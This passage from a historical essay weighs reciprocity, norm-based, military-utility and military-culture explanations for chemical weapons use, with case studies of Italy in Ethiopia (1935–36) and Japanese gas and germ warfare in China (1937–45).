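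Other writers explain restraint by power rather than by civilisation, as Price does. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva quotes the view that states are more likely to restrict weapons that could narrow the gap between the strong and the weak. This view fits the period after 1945, when the great powers had nuclear weapons and people began to call gas the poor man's atomic bomb. It fits the 1920s badly, because gas was then a weapon of industrial powers, and the United States promoted the ban while recognising that it would give up a material advantage.

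### A hierarchy of victims

In *A Conditional Norm* (2020), Güneş Murat Tezcür and Doreen Horschig argue that the distinction between civilised and uncivilised enemies outlived the colonial empires. They follow the archival record of gas attacks from the colonial wars of the 1920s and 1930s to the civil wars of the modern Middle East. Using the philosopher Judith Butler's distinction between lives that other people grieve for and lives they do not, they conclude that the ban on gas has always been conditional on a hierarchy of victims.

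A conditional norm of this kind makes it easier for an attacker to justify using gas against people it regards as outside the civilised order, an attitude Churchill expressed in 1919 when he favoured gas against "uncivilised tribes". It also leads outside governments to respond weakly, and other potential attackers can see that gassing such people brings little punishment.

*Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims* (Horschig and Tezcür 2021) illustrates the role of outside states and organizations with two recent cases. In March 2018, Russian agents in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. Western governments expelled dozens of Russian diplomats, and the international chemical weapons inspectorate quickly opened an investigation at Britain's request. Two years earlier, Amnesty International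 had accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons in Darfur. The inspectorate did not investigate, and its member states even admitted Sudan to its executive council.

The comparison is striking but not quite fair. Horschig and Tezcür accept that some of Amnesty's findings needed stronger evidence. Britain was also reporting an attack on its own soil, whereas in Darfur the accused government controlled the territory. Skripal was Russian, as was the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, whose poisoning inside Russia in 2020 drew a much slower response. Unlike Navalny, Skripal had a powerful foreign government, in effect an ally, to take up his case.

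Several of the historical examples are weak evidence that contempt for the victims mattered, because the outside powers had interests that might have kept them quiet whoever was attacked. In the 1960s the United States was using herbicides in Vietnam and did not want to draw attention to them, so it criticised Egypt only mildly for using gas in Yemen. In the 1980s it gave priority to its relations with Iraq. To show that contempt mattered, one would need cases in which outside powers had similar interests but different opinions of the people under attack.

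Algeria is a harder case for the theory. France was still testing chemical weapons during the Algerian war of 1954–62, the insurgents could not retaliate in kind, and French forces used indiscriminate violence against Algerians. If low status removes the protection of the norm, France might well have used gas. In a note, Tezcür and Horschig suggest that France did not need gas because its military superiority was so complete, though they add that a proper answer would take extensive research. Their suggestion is plausible, but it explains the case mainly by military usefulness rather than by the norm. Their theory seems to require that the attacker both despise the victim and see some advantage in gas.

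The analyst Luke O'Brien, whom Horschig and Tezcür discuss, sees more strength in the norm, because the attackers in these wars kept their use of gas secret and limited its scale. Horschig and Tezcür reply that secrecy cannot explain why other governments did so little once they knew. Both points can be true, since an attacker may hide its use of gas because it expects a penalty and then find that nobody imposes one.

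### When status and retaliation point in different directions

The Ethiopians, the Chinese, and the Iranians and Kurds whom Iraq attacked had little or no gas and, according to Horschig and Tezcür, also stood low in the international hierarchy, so both the reciprocity account and the conditional norm predict that attackers would use gas on them. The predictions differ when the attacker despises an enemy who can retaliate or respects one who cannot.

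Germany despised the Soviets on racial grounds but held back from using gas against their army, which had gas too. This counts in favour of fear of retaliation, and against status, as the reason for restraint. A defender of Price could reply that being civilised was not a matter of race. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* cites the historian Michael Adas, who found that Westerners ranked other societies chiefly by their technology, and by that standard the Soviet Union stood fairly high. But a country with advanced technology can usually make gas, so if status depends on technology, the two explanations are very hard to tell apart.

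Respected enemies without gas are harder to find, because respected states have usually had gas themselves or an ally that did. Germany conquered Denmark and Norway in 1940 without using gas, but Britain could have retaliated on their behalf, and the Germans were winning anyway.

Price and Tannenwald list several wars in which a state with gas did not use it on an enemy who could not retaliate in kind, including those in Korea, Algeria and Vietnam. These examples count against the claim that states always use gas when they have no retaliation to fear. They also fit poorly with the idea that the norm protected only peoples regarded as civilised, since colonial powers had not treated Koreans, Algerians or Vietnamese as equals. If a norm restrained anyone in these wars, it had become broader than the one Price describes for the 1930s.

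Even a leader who accepts the norm may be willing to break it. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, examines General George Marshall's proposal to use gas against Japanese forces in 1945. Drawing on psychological research into difficult trade-offs, he argues that a taboo can stop restraining leaders when it conflicts with another norm. For Marshall, the obvious competing norm was his duty to save American soldiers' lives. If Dolan is right, a norm may restrain a strong state in most of its wars but fail in one with especially heavy casualties.

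### What gas adds to high explosive

The reciprocity and norm accounts both depend on the assumption that armies would often have gained something from gas. Proponents of the military-utility account doubt this. Gas does most harm to people who are crowded together, cannot move away and have no protection. After the First World War, the leading armies learned to disperse and keep moving, and issued masks. Wind and weather make gas unpredictable, and it can hurt the attacker's own troops or contaminate ground that they then have to avoid. If this view is right, armies should use gas mainly in static wars of attrition and in attacks on civilians or rebels. The Iran–Iraq War fits well, because it had long fixed fronts and massed infantry assaults much like those of 1914–18.

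*Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, an essay on the historian Bret Devereaux's blog ACOUP, argues for the military-usefulness view by comparing gas with the explosives an army could use instead. Devereaux concludes that a ton of explosive is more useful than a ton of gas against a protected army. A modern military mask costs about $270 and a protective suit somewhat less, compared with roughly $700 for a soldier's rifle, but nothing a soldier can wear will stop a large bomb.

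Devereaux combines this with the political scientist Stephen Biddle's idea of a "modern system" of fighting, which relies on concealment, rapid movement and junior officers who can make their own decisions. The system requires costly equipment and extensive training. Armies that have mastered it gain little from using gas on each other, because both sides are protected and mobile. They also don't need gas against weaker armies, which they can defeat with conventional weapons. Gas is therefore most useful in wars between two armies that cannot fight in the modern way. He says Iraq in the 1980s and the Syrian government in its civil war used gas because their conventional forces were performing badly.

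This differs from Morrow's prediction that the stronger side is more likely to break a ban. Italy was much stronger than Ethiopia, which fits that prediction. But SIPRI's *Italo Ethiopian war* dates the first apparent use of gas to the Ethiopian offensive of December 1935, which had checked the Italian advance. The campaign therefore gives some support to both readings.

Devereaux argues that great powers ban weapons only after those weapons have stopped being useful. Many of the states that have given up chemical weapons refuse to give up landmines, cluster munitions or nuclear weapons, which they still expect to need. This comparison seriously weakens the view that moral disgust is enough to ban an effective weapon.

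Supporters of the norm account reply that soldiers never agreed that gas was useless. During the Second World War, the US military tested it for use against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels. Price and Tannenwald report that even the most cautious assessments found it would be effective, and Price quotes Brigadier General Alden Waitt, who called it "the most promising of all weapons" for that purpose. Troops in caves are a static target, so the tests are consistent with the utility account of where gas works. But the United States did not use gas there, which the utility account does not easily explain.

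Price also replies that a weapon's usefulness depends partly on how much effort an army puts into it, and that the stigma discouraged this effort. Evidence from the Cold War supports ACOUP on this point. Devereaux describes how both superpowers spent decades looking for a worthwhile role for chemical weapons and gradually lost interest. They had plenty of money and few scruples about research, so the stigma is unlikely to be the whole reason they failed to find one.

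Devereaux accepts that a government that uses gas loses goodwill abroad and may demoralise its soldiers, though he considers these drawbacks secondary. But they exist only because people condemn gas, so they are evidence for the view that restraint rests on norms. Where gas has only a small advantage over explosives, they might be enough to deter a government from using it.

His argument about the Second World War is also partly circular. He doubts that Stalin would have refrained from using gas with the Germans close to Moscow if he had thought it could win the war, and takes Stalin's restraint as a sign that gas could not. But fear of German retaliation would also explain that restraint. Non-use alone cannot show that a weapon was useless. Tests, training manuals and staff assessments from before the decision are better evidence of its military value.

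### What armies believe about their weapons

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro is more interested in what armed forces believe about gas than in how well it works. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, he asks how states can keep to limits on warfare that both sides want. He looks for the answer in military culture, meaning a service's settled beliefs about how to fight. These beliefs affect what the service buys and trains for, and therefore which options a government has when war comes.

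In his wider work, Legro compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, which governments had also hoped to limit. An enemy could retaliate against all three, but restraint lasted only with gas. Legro argues that restraint failed with the other two because some services had built their plans around submarines or bombers and pressed to use them, whereas neither the British nor the German army had done so with gas.

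Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, adds that many of Germany's newest agents were not ready when the war began. Early victories with conventional weapons and a growing shortage of raw materials then led Germany to give gas less attention. He thinks Germany would have done so even without the fear of Allied retaliation, but he accepts that this fear significantly influenced the armed forces. His explanation therefore adds to the reciprocity account more than it replaces it. Price and Tannenwald object that officers' resistance to new weapons, though common, rarely ends in complete abstinence. In their view, the stigma turned ordinary reluctance into lasting non-use.

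Legro's theory explains asymmetric use less well. An army brings the same culture to every war, yet Japan used gas for years in China without waging gas warfare against the United States. A doctrine that favoured gas could help explain why Japan had it ready, but it could not explain the choice of enemy unless the doctrine itself treated some enemies differently.

### One kind of victim, three explanations

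The enemy's characteristics have to explain that choice, but the relevant ones usually occur together. A country with no chemical industry can make neither gas nor masks in quantity, so a country that cannot retaliate with gas usually lacks protection against it too. Such a country was often poor and short of powerful allies, and the imperial powers of the early twentieth century were likely to regard it as uncivilised. Ethiopia fitted this description in every respect. Britain in 1940, by contrast, had its own gas, masks for its civilians and the status of a great power.

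The inequality from the worked example, g ≤ p·c·d/(1 − d) + a, helps show why this is a problem. The target's lack of masks raises the attacker's gain (g), its lack of gas usually lowers the chance of a reply in kind (p), and its low status lowers the penalty that others impose (a).

Suppose that an attacker would gain 6 from using gas, expects replies that would cost it 4, and expects other penalties that would also cost it 4. It holds back, because 6 is less than 8. Now change one thing at a time:

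- If the victim has no masks and the gain rises to 10, the attacker uses gas, since 10 is more than 8.
- If the victim cannot retaliate, the total cost falls to 4 and the attacker uses gas for a gain of 6.
- If outsiders care little about the victim and their penalties fall to 1, the total cost is 5, and the attacker again uses gas.

Any one of these changes would be enough. Against a country like Ethiopia all of them apply, and the fact that gas was used does not reveal which one mattered. (The inequality leaves out one possibility, that a government finds gas so unacceptable that it never makes the calculation.)

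Finding a war in which the victim acquired masks but no gas would be more useful than collecting more examples of the same kind, which would not solve the problem. If the attacks then became less frequent, this would suggest the attacker had been exploiting the lack of protection. Attacks that continued against well-protected troops would be hard to explain by military usefulness alone.

The first row of the table below describes the usual victim of asymmetric use, and each later row changes only one feature. Each account's predictions are tendencies, and they assume that the attacker has gas and that only that account's factor matters. The universal norm is the simplest norm account, in which the victim's identity makes no difference.

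| Enemy | Reciprocity account | Universal norm | Conditional norm | Military-utility account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot retaliate, unprotected, despised | Use | Restraint | Use | Use |
| **Can retaliate**, unprotected, despised | Restraint | Restraint | Use | Use |
| Cannot retaliate, **protected**, despised | Use | Restraint | Use | Non-use |
| Cannot retaliate, unprotected, **respected** | Use | Restraint | Restraint | Use |

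## Italian gas in Ethiopia, 1935–36

Ethiopia could not retaliate in kind, had no protection against gas and was despised. Any of these could explain why Italy used gas, so the timing of the attacks is better evidence of its motives than the fact that they happened. The Italian historian Angelo Del Boca spent decades recovering Mussolini's telegrams to his generals, which show when Mussolini allowed gas, when he stopped it and whose reaction worried him.

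Italy and Ethiopia had both ratified the Geneva Protocol, but this did not protect Ethiopia. According to *Proteste inascoltate* (Carnevale, 2023), a study of the war's diplomatic records, Emperor Haile Selassie joined the Protocol because he saw the danger of gas and wanted grounds for an appeal to the League of Nations.

### From the invasion to the first gas attacks

Italy's 1926 plan for invading Ethiopia already included gas, and in December 1934 Mussolini told his commanders to secure "absolute superiority" in artillery and gas. *Entgrenzte Kriegsgewalt* (Mattioli, 2003) describes a 1932 letter in which Emilio De Bono, later the first commander of the invasion, argued that air attacks would spread panic among Ethiopian troops, who had no protection against gas. The Italian air force had already used gas against rebels in Libya in 1928 and 1930, and the outside world had not noticed.

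Italy invaded on 3 October 1935 from its colonies of Eritrea in the north and Somalia in the south. De Bono's northern army advanced quickly for about six weeks and then stopped to secure its supply lines. Mussolini wanted a fast victory, so in November he replaced De Bono with Marshal Pietro Badoglio. General Rodolfo Graziani commanded in the south.

In mid-December, before Badoglio had resumed the advance, the Ethiopians launched what became known as the Christmas offensive. Troops under Ras Imru, one of the emperor's senior commanders, drove an Italian division back 60 kilometres. Badoglio asked for more divisions and considered pulling his whole force back to the Eritrean border.

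On 22 and 23 December, as Imru's men crossed the Takkaze river, Italian aircraft attacked them with mustard gas, which blisters the skin and damages the eyes and lungs. Imru told Del Boca thirty years later that the gas had burned several hundred of his soldiers on their bare feet, hands and faces. It also hit farmers who had brought their herds to the river. His officers asked him what to do, and he had no answer. Graziani's aircraft first used gas in the south on 24 December.

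Western newspapers had reported Italian gas attacks in October, but Carnevale considers those reports false. He connects them with a proposal by Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, to spread news of gas attacks as soon as war broke out, with or without evidence. Vansittart hoped the publicity would deter Italy from using gas.

*The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) dates the last reported use to April 1936, shortly before Italy took the capital, Addis Ababa, and annexed the country. That date applies only to the war between the two armies. Mussolini authorised gas against the Ethiopian resistance in June 1936, and the air force kept using it until 1939.

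The number of gas bombs Italy dropped is uncertain. An American military intelligence bulletin of 1941, based on British information, listed 4,336 mustard gas bombs and 540 bombs containing an arsenic-based irritant. Italian files give much lower numbers. A secret air force report of 1953 listed 1,020 large mustard gas bombs on the northern front and 538 smaller gas bombs on the southern one. Italy had shipped at least twice that many to East Africa, so the American figure may include bombs it never dropped.

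The casualty figures are even less reliable. A 1962 Soviet manual attributed 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties to gas, but the Ethiopian government later counted 275,000 victims in the seven months of war, which casts doubt on both the Soviet total and the share attributed to gas. Del Boca estimated that gas bombing had killed several thousand people by the end of April 1936, while Haile Selassie spoke of tens of thousands. Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever establish accurate numbers.

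### What Mussolini ordered

The dates below come from Carnevale and from TWL Ethiopia's *League of Nations Sanctions*, which prints several of the telegrams in English.

| Date | Order or event |
|---|---|
| 27 October 1935 | Mussolini authorises Graziani to use gas |
| 16 December | He authorises Graziani again, for "supreme" reasons of defence |
| 22–23 December | Badoglio's aircraft attack at the Takkaze |
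| 24 December | Graziani's aircraft make their first gas attack |
| 28 December | Mussolini authorises Badoglio to use any gas, "even on a vast scale" |
| 30 December | Haile Selassie protests to the League |
| 5 January 1936 | Mussolini tells Badoglio to suspend the use of gas |
| 12–15 January | Graziani uses gas at the battle of Ganale Doria |
| About 19 January | Mussolini authorises Badoglio to use "all means of war" |

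Mussolini had authorised gas before the first attacks, but only on the southern front. In the north, Badoglio used it about five days before he received written permission. The analyst Luke O'Brien (2017), in *Echoes of the Past*, takes this as a sign that a local commander exceeded his authority. If he did, Mussolini did not object. Mussolini had been planning for gas for a year, and his reply gave Badoglio more freedom than he had given Graziani in the south.

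The telegram of 5 January suspended the use of gas "until the Geneva meetings", where the League was due to discuss the war, unless Badoglio needed it out of "supreme offensive or defensive necessity". Fulvio Suvich, under-secretary at the Italian foreign ministry, also advised Mussolini to avoid more gas attacks because of the political repercussions. Italian aircraft had recently bombed a Swedish field hospital, causing anger around the world.

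The Ethiopians were no more able to retaliate in January than in December, so fear of retaliation cannot explain the suspension. In the worked example's terms, *p*, the chance of retaliation in kind, stayed at zero, while *a*, the other disadvantages of using gas, rose for about two weeks. The suspension is unusually direct evidence that a government with nothing to fear from its victim still cared how outsiders would react.

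The suspension gave the Ethiopians little relief. Graziani used 1,700 kilograms of gas at Ganale Doria while it was supposedly in force. In January as a whole, the air force dropped 370 large mustard gas bombs in the north, nearly as many as the 423 it dropped in February. Mussolini seems to have wanted to avoid bad publicity at an awkward moment, and he left his generals a large exception.

He also refused a request to use gas on the towns of Dire Dawa and Harar because he feared an international outcry, and he forbade any terror bombing of Addis Ababa because foreigners lived there. Mattioli finds that gas attacks stopped for a few days whenever foreign protests were loudest, and resumed when the protests died down.

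Italy did not use germ weapons. According to Carnevale, Mussolini authorised them in February 1936, but Badoglio refused to use them because nobody could predict the consequences. Mattioli credits the decision to Mussolini, who feared political damage and harm to his own soldiers. In both accounts, Italy chose not to use a banned weapon even though Ethiopia could not retaliate in kind. This counts against the claim that an enemy's inability to retaliate is enough to cause a violation, but it does not show much moral restraint, because the weapons also endangered Italian troops.

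### Excuses and denials

Italy's main legal argument was that the Protocol did not forbid gas as a reprisal for war crimes. Italian diplomats accused the Ethiopians of mutilating prisoners and of firing dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body. According to the ICRC's *The cross in the crosshairs*, both countries had ratified the 1899 declaration against such bullets.

Some of the accusations were true. Ethiopian soldiers castrated and killed prisoners, and in early 1936 Ethiopians killed and mutilated Italian labourers at a construction camp. The evidence about the bullets was more doubtful. Britain admitted that its manufacturers had exported about a thousand in 1934 for hunting lions. A later Italian dossier blaming British suppliers contained evidence forged by a fixer close to the Italian embassy in London, and Italy's delegate never presented it to the League Council.

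The dates are strong evidence against Italy's claim that it used gas in reprisal. Its best-known example was Tito Minniti, an airman who came down behind Ethiopian lines, but Ethiopians killed him on 26 December, two days after Graziani's first gas attack and at least three days after Badoglio's. Italy's campaign accusing Ethiopia of using dum-dum bullets did begin before the gas attacks, but only in December, more than a month after Mussolini first authorised gas. The Ethiopian foreign minister warned the League on 24 December that Italy might use the accusations to cover its own violations. Giorgio Rochat, the military historian whose 1988 study of the gas campaign is the fullest, thought the reprisal argument made no sense. *Violenza militare* (2022), a teaching guide from the Italian partisans' association ANPI, quotes his conclusions.

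Mussolini also told his delegate at Geneva, Baron Pompeo Aloisi, to say that the gas was not fatal and only disabled the enemy for a few hours. The claim was false, as the deaths at the Takkaze had shown. It also comes close to defending gas as humane, which Price and Tannenwald say Italy did not attempt.

At home the government kept quiet about the gas. It forbade Italian war correspondents to mention it, and Italian forces pressed captured foreign doctors to sign statements denying that they had seen its effects. Pilots dropped gas well away from Italian troops, mainly for the troops' safety, so many veterans could later deny in good faith that Italy had used it. Some Italian propaganda postcards nevertheless showed gas attacks, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Charles Stephenson's 2024 history of the gas war.

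The denials continued long after the war. Del Boca published Ethiopian testimony in 1965, when the archives were still closed, and veterans accused him of dishonouring Italy. The most prominent was the journalist Indro Montanelli, who had fought in Ethiopia as a volunteer. By 1979 he accepted that Italy had used gas but maintained that the amounts were too small to affect the war. In 1995 the defence ministry told the army to search its files, and in March 1996 the defence minister, Domenico Corcione, publicly admitted that Italian forces had used gas.

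### The League and Haile Selassie's appeal

The League ruled by fifty votes to one in October 1935 that Italy had gone to war illegally. Its economic sanctions took effect on 18 November, about five weeks before the first gas attack, so they punished the invasion, not the use of gas. They left out oil and steel, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Mussolini later told Hitler that an oil embargo would have forced him to leave Ethiopia within a week. He may have exaggerated, but Aloisi also recalled that the prospect had made him extremely nervous. For Mussolini, the danger of using gas was that it might provoke the League into embargoing oil.

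Ethiopia asked for an impartial inquiry on 3 January 1936, but the League Council left any investigation to the Red Cross. When Ethiopia appealed to the parties to the Geneva Protocol in March, the United States replied that it had not ratified the treaty. In April the British delegation gave a League committee confidential proof that Italy was using gas. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, wanted an inquiry into Italy's conduct alone. He told his French counterpart that a government was responsible for the use of gas, whereas undisciplined soldiers had committed the Ethiopian atrocities. Morrow draws a similar distinction when he explains why gas should be easier to police than the killing of prisoners.

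France insisted on investigating both sides. The Red Cross refused to share its evidence because it had to remain neutral. The committee finally asked both countries to obey the laws of war. On 20 April Aloisi told the Council that no convention prevented a state from using gas in reprisal for atrocities. Eden condemned the gas attacks at the same session, but only the Portuguese and Australian delegates supported him.

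Britain and France hoped to keep Mussolini on their side against Germany, which was reason enough to avoid a confrontation whoever the victims were. Eden's private reasoning fits the idea of a conditional norm better. He told other ministers in March that they had to prevent the dictatorships from using gas in a future European war, so he was evidently thinking about the precedent for Europe as well as about Ethiopia.

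Haile Selassie went into exile in May, and on 30 June he became the first head of state to address the League's Assembly. Italian journalists whistled at him until officials removed them. He described a deadly rain that fell on soldiers, civilians, cattle and rivers, and said Italy had attacked people far from the fighting to terrorise them. Mattioli considers the speech largely accurate, though exaggerated in places. The emperor reminded the great powers that they had promised security to small states, warned that those states might one day share Ethiopia's fate, and asked what the powers intended to do. On 4 July the League voted to end the sanctions.

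### Why Italy used gas

Rochat thought that the Ethiopians' complete inability to retaliate had made the decision much easier, as had the remoteness of the war and Italian contempt for the population. Mattioli lists five conditions that favoured gas:

- Italy's leaders were willing to fight without limits.
- Ethiopia could not reply with gas.
- The League and the western powers were indifferent.
- Pilots killed from a distance.
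- Racism was widespread among the invaders, and especially strong in the air force.

Most of these conditions already existed in October, when Italy was not yet using gas. Italy had also been building up large stocks in East Africa since the summer, so supply was not the obstacle. Graziani had held permission to use gas for eight weeks without doing so. The main change in December was that the Ethiopians were advancing. Gas use therefore began when Italian commanders had a pressing military need for it, as the military-utility account would predict.

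The eleven-week delay fits Morrow's model poorly, since he expects a side that gains from gas to use it from the start. Mussolini may have expected to win without gas and been unwilling to risk harsher sanctions for a small gain. The gain would have looked larger once his army was in trouble.

The Italians valued gas partly because the Ethiopians had no defence against it. In a 1932 letter, De Bono mentioned their lack of protection but not their inability to retaliate in kind. Ethiopia ordered only 3,000 masks, from Japan, and they arrived after the war. Masks would not have been enough, because mustard gas burns exposed skin and most of the soldiers fought barefoot. If Ethiopia had obtained gas but no protective clothing, Italian commanders would still have had a strong military reason to use gas.

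Italian planners had little reason to discuss an Ethiopian gas attack they thought impossible, so their silence does not prove that retaliation was irrelevant. In May 1935 Italy's ambassador in Paris complained that six foreign ships had delivered gas for Ethiopia. The story was false. Italy may have invented it to stop arms deliveries, and Italian pressure did help prevent them. But if officials in Rome believed the story, they took the possibility of Ethiopian gas seriously.

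Scholars disagree about how much gas contributed to Italy's victory. Grip and Hart think it helped turn the fighting in Italy's favour. Carnevale and Mattioli conclude that it was not decisive, and Mattioli thinks Italy would have won without it. But Badoglio did not know in December 1935 how much gas would help, so what he expected from it matters more for explaining his decision than what it achieved.

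### The same army against Britain

Italy entered the Second World War in June 1940 and fought British forces in North Africa until 1943. It did not wage gas warfare against them, although it had the means. Grip and Hart report that British troops captured 96 drums of a blistering agent, probably mustard gas, near Benghazi in Libya.

The comparison is useful because much else stayed the same. Mussolini was still in power, and Graziani commanded in Libya when a much smaller British force routed his army in the winter of 1940–41, a far worse defeat than the Christmas offensive. If a military setback were enough to make Italian leaders use gas, they should have used it then. They did not object to gas in general, since the air force had been using it on Ethiopian guerrillas as recently as 1939.

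Italy did not use gas against British forces in 1940–43. Britain could have retaliated with gas, and its bombers could reach Italian cities. Carnevale attributes the absence of gas from the battlefields of the Second World War to fear of retaliation, though he relies on Rochat for this and cites no Italian order from those years. The explanation is plausible, but gas was also less useful against British soldiers, who had masks and moved quickly across open desert. They were also Europeans, whom Italian leaders did not regard as savages. Italy's restraint strengthens the case that its use of gas depended on the enemy, but does not show which difference between the British and the Ethiopians was responsible.

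## Japanese gas and germ weapons in China, 1937–45

Italy fought Ethiopia and Britain several years apart, so other changes in between might explain why it used gas against Ethiopia but not Britain. Japan offers a closer comparison. Its army was already at war with China when Japan attacked the United States and Britain in December 1941. From then until August 1945, the same high command fought one enemy that could not retaliate in kind and others that could.

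*No Retaliation in Kind* (Grunden, 2017), a study based on postwar American interrogations of Japanese officers, concludes that Japan's decisions depended mainly on whether it thought the enemy could reply with gas, and less on legal prohibitions.

### From irritants to lethal gas

*Ōkunoshima and Japan's Chemical Arsenal* (Doglia, 2018) reports that the Japanese army's garrison in Taiwan, then a colony, used lethal gas against rebels in 1930 without approval from Tokyo. When full-scale war with China began in July 1937, the army ministry forbade lethal gas because it feared international repercussions.

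The first reported attack with irritants came on 18 July 1937, eleven days after the war began. Japanese troops mostly used tear gas and a smoke that caused sneezing and vomiting. Their officers called the smoke "special smoke" and said it was not poison gas, but an army manual of April 1939 recorded that Chinese soldiers had suffocated while pressing their faces into the ground to escape it.

The historians Awaya Kentarō and Yoshimi Yoshiaki found Japanese army documents that show how gas became routine. *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* (Wakabayashi 1994) summarises their findings. At first, units used gas for tests and to gain experience for an expected war with the Soviet Union. Many field commanders objected because they thought it was demeaning and feared their troops would come to depend on it. By the spring of 1938, the Chinese were resisting so strongly that commanders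 set these objections aside.

Historians and wartime investigators give different dates for the first use of lethal gas. Doglia describes regular use between December 1938 and July 1940, while according to an American summary quoted by Grunden, there was no proof of any before the autumn of 1939. But in July 1938 a British doctor, H. Talbot, examined 19 Chinese soldiers from the fighting at Matang, on the Yangtze river. One had lost both eyes and most had damaged lungs. Talbot expected five of the 19 to die and blamed a mustard-type gas. An American gas officer who read the report suspected a different blister agent and thought the Japanese were running a small field test on the Chinese.

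Whatever happened at Matang, Imperial Headquarters in Tokyo ordered field units on 13 May 1939 to use lethal blister agents and study their value in operations.

The League of Nations had condemned Japan's use of gas a year earlier, in May 1938, but did nothing to stop it. Doglia suggests that the League's weak response to Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia may have encouraged Japan. If so, Japan's leaders had restricted the army to irritants in 1937 because they feared outside penalties, and that fear faded once they saw how little the League would do.

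### Wuhan and Yichang

Japanese troops used irritants in the battle for Xuzhou in May 1938 and again that summer and autumn as they advanced up the Yangtze to Wuhan. Hata Shunroku, who commanded the army in central China, told his interrogators that Tokyo had approved his request for tear and sneezing gas. Most Chinese soldiers had no masks, he said, and would "break and run" as soon as his men used the gas. Historydraft's *Hirohito*, an online timeline, says the emperor authorised gas on 375 occasions during the Wuhan campaign, but cites no document.

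In October 1941, Chinese troops broke through the ring of Japanese strongpoints around Yichang, and the defenders bombarded them with gas shells and bombs. A Chinese military spokesman reported 1,350 gas casualties, of whom 750 died. According to Grunden, an investigation by an American gas officer confirmed 1,600 casualties and 600 deaths. Awaya and Yoshimi believe that only the gas saved the Japanese from a disastrous defeat.

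Gas was therefore useful to the Japanese army in both attack and defence, much of the advantage coming from the fact that Chinese troops had less protection than its own. In October 1937 the army set up a field laboratory in Shanghai to find out how well China had prepared for gas warfare. According to the 1939 manual, Chinese masks were poor, many soldiers had none and others did not know how to use them. Japanese planners clearly cared about China's lack of masks, as De Bono had cared about Ethiopia's.

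### Counting the attacks

The three main counts of gas attacks come from the Chinese side. *The Use of Gas*, a newspaper report of October 1941 (Papers Past), gives the first. *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* (Wakabayashi, 1992) compares the other two.

| Compiler | Attacks | Casualties | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Military Council, 1941 | 876 | Not given | July 1937 to June 1941 |
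| Nationalist government, 1946 | 1,312 | 36,968 | Almost entirely battles with regular troops |
| Chi Hsüeh-jen, 1991 | 2,091 | About 80,000 | Also includes Communist guerrillas and civilians |

The Chinese army published Chi's book while China wanted Japan to remove some two million gas shells and canisters it had left behind, so the government had an interest in a high figure. But Awaya considered the book highly reliable because it agrees with Japanese army records on many points. Grunden still regards all such totals as uncertain.

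Chi could identify the gas in 671 attacks, and it was lethal in 125 of them, just under a fifth. Among regular troops, about 6,000 of the 47,000 casualties died. These numbers probably understate the deaths gas caused. Awaya found that Japanese soldiers often used it to disable their enemies and then killed them with bayonets or bullets.

The guerrillas suffered far more from each attack. Chi lists 423 gas attacks on them, with 33,000 casualties, which is about 78 per attack, compared with 28 for regular troops. Many of the victims were civilians, who were even less likely than soldiers to have masks. Neither the guerrillas nor the regular army could retaliate in kind, so a difference in retaliatory power cannot account for this gap. (Wakabayashi's 1994 article says that Communist troops and civilians made up almost 80 per cent of all gas victims, but Chi's figures give about 41 per cent.)

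### Plague in Chinese cities and the report from Nomonhan

The Japanese army's germ warfare organisation, Unit 731, operated in occupied Manchuria from 1936 and experimented on prisoners. Between 1940 and 1942 Japan used germ weapons against Chinese cities, including Ningbo, causing outbreaks of plague.

Estimates of deaths from Japanese germ warfare differ enormously. Guillemin (2017) writes in *China’s CBW Charges Against Japan at the Tokyo War Crimes Tribunal* that the plague attacks killed hundreds of people and terrorised thousands. Mizumoto, in *生物・化学兵器と旧日本軍の毒ガス兵器*, a Japanese survey of chemical and biological weapons, puts Chinese deaths from the germ warfare programme at more than 20,000 and reports a Chinese claim of over 200,000. The estimates may cover different events, and any count depends on how many later deaths in an epidemic are attributed to the original attack.

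China could not retaliate with germ weapons, and it had trouble convincing its allies that the attacks had happened. In 1942 British and American experts dismissed its report as not credible. An outbreak of plague can look natural, so a government that causes one may escape retaliation because nobody can prove what it did.

Nomonhan, on the border between Manchuria and Mongolia, is the most awkward case for the reciprocity account. Japanese and Soviet forces fought a major battle there in 1939, and Mizumoto lists it among at least four places where Japan used germ weapons in combat. The Soviet Union had gas and, according to Mizumoto, had been developing germ weapons since the 1920s. If Japan did use germ weapons at Nomonhan, it used a banned weapon against an enemy that probably could have retaliated in kind.

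Mizumoto gives no details of the attack or its effects, so it is hard to know how much weight the case deserves. Even a confirmed attack would not quite show that Japan was indifferent to retaliation, because an enemy that does not realise it has been attacked will not retaliate. Secrecy could have protected Japan from the Soviet Union much as China's weakness protected it from China, though a gas attack would have been much harder to hide from the soldiers exposed to it.

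The army's preparations for gas warfare against the Soviet Union also count against a simple version of the reciprocity account. Besides the early tests in China, Hirohito approved an order in May 1939 for field studies of chemical warfare along the Soviet border. Japanese planners evidently thought a gas war with a well-armed enemy was possible, though they may have expected the Soviets to start it.

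### A different rule for western enemies

In July 1940 Hirohito approved the army's use of gas in southern China. When Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina a year later, the army chief of staff, Sugiyama Hajime, forbade them to use it. Both orders appear in Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), a blog post that excerpts Herbert Bix's biography of the emperor. Bix presumes that Tokyo did not want to use gas against western nations that could retaliate in kind.

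This motive is inferred, and the French authorities had agreed to let the troops in, so there was little fighting in which gas might have helped. Still, the high command thought it important enough to ban gas explicitly. Less than three months later, Japanese troops in China used gas on a large scale at Yichang.

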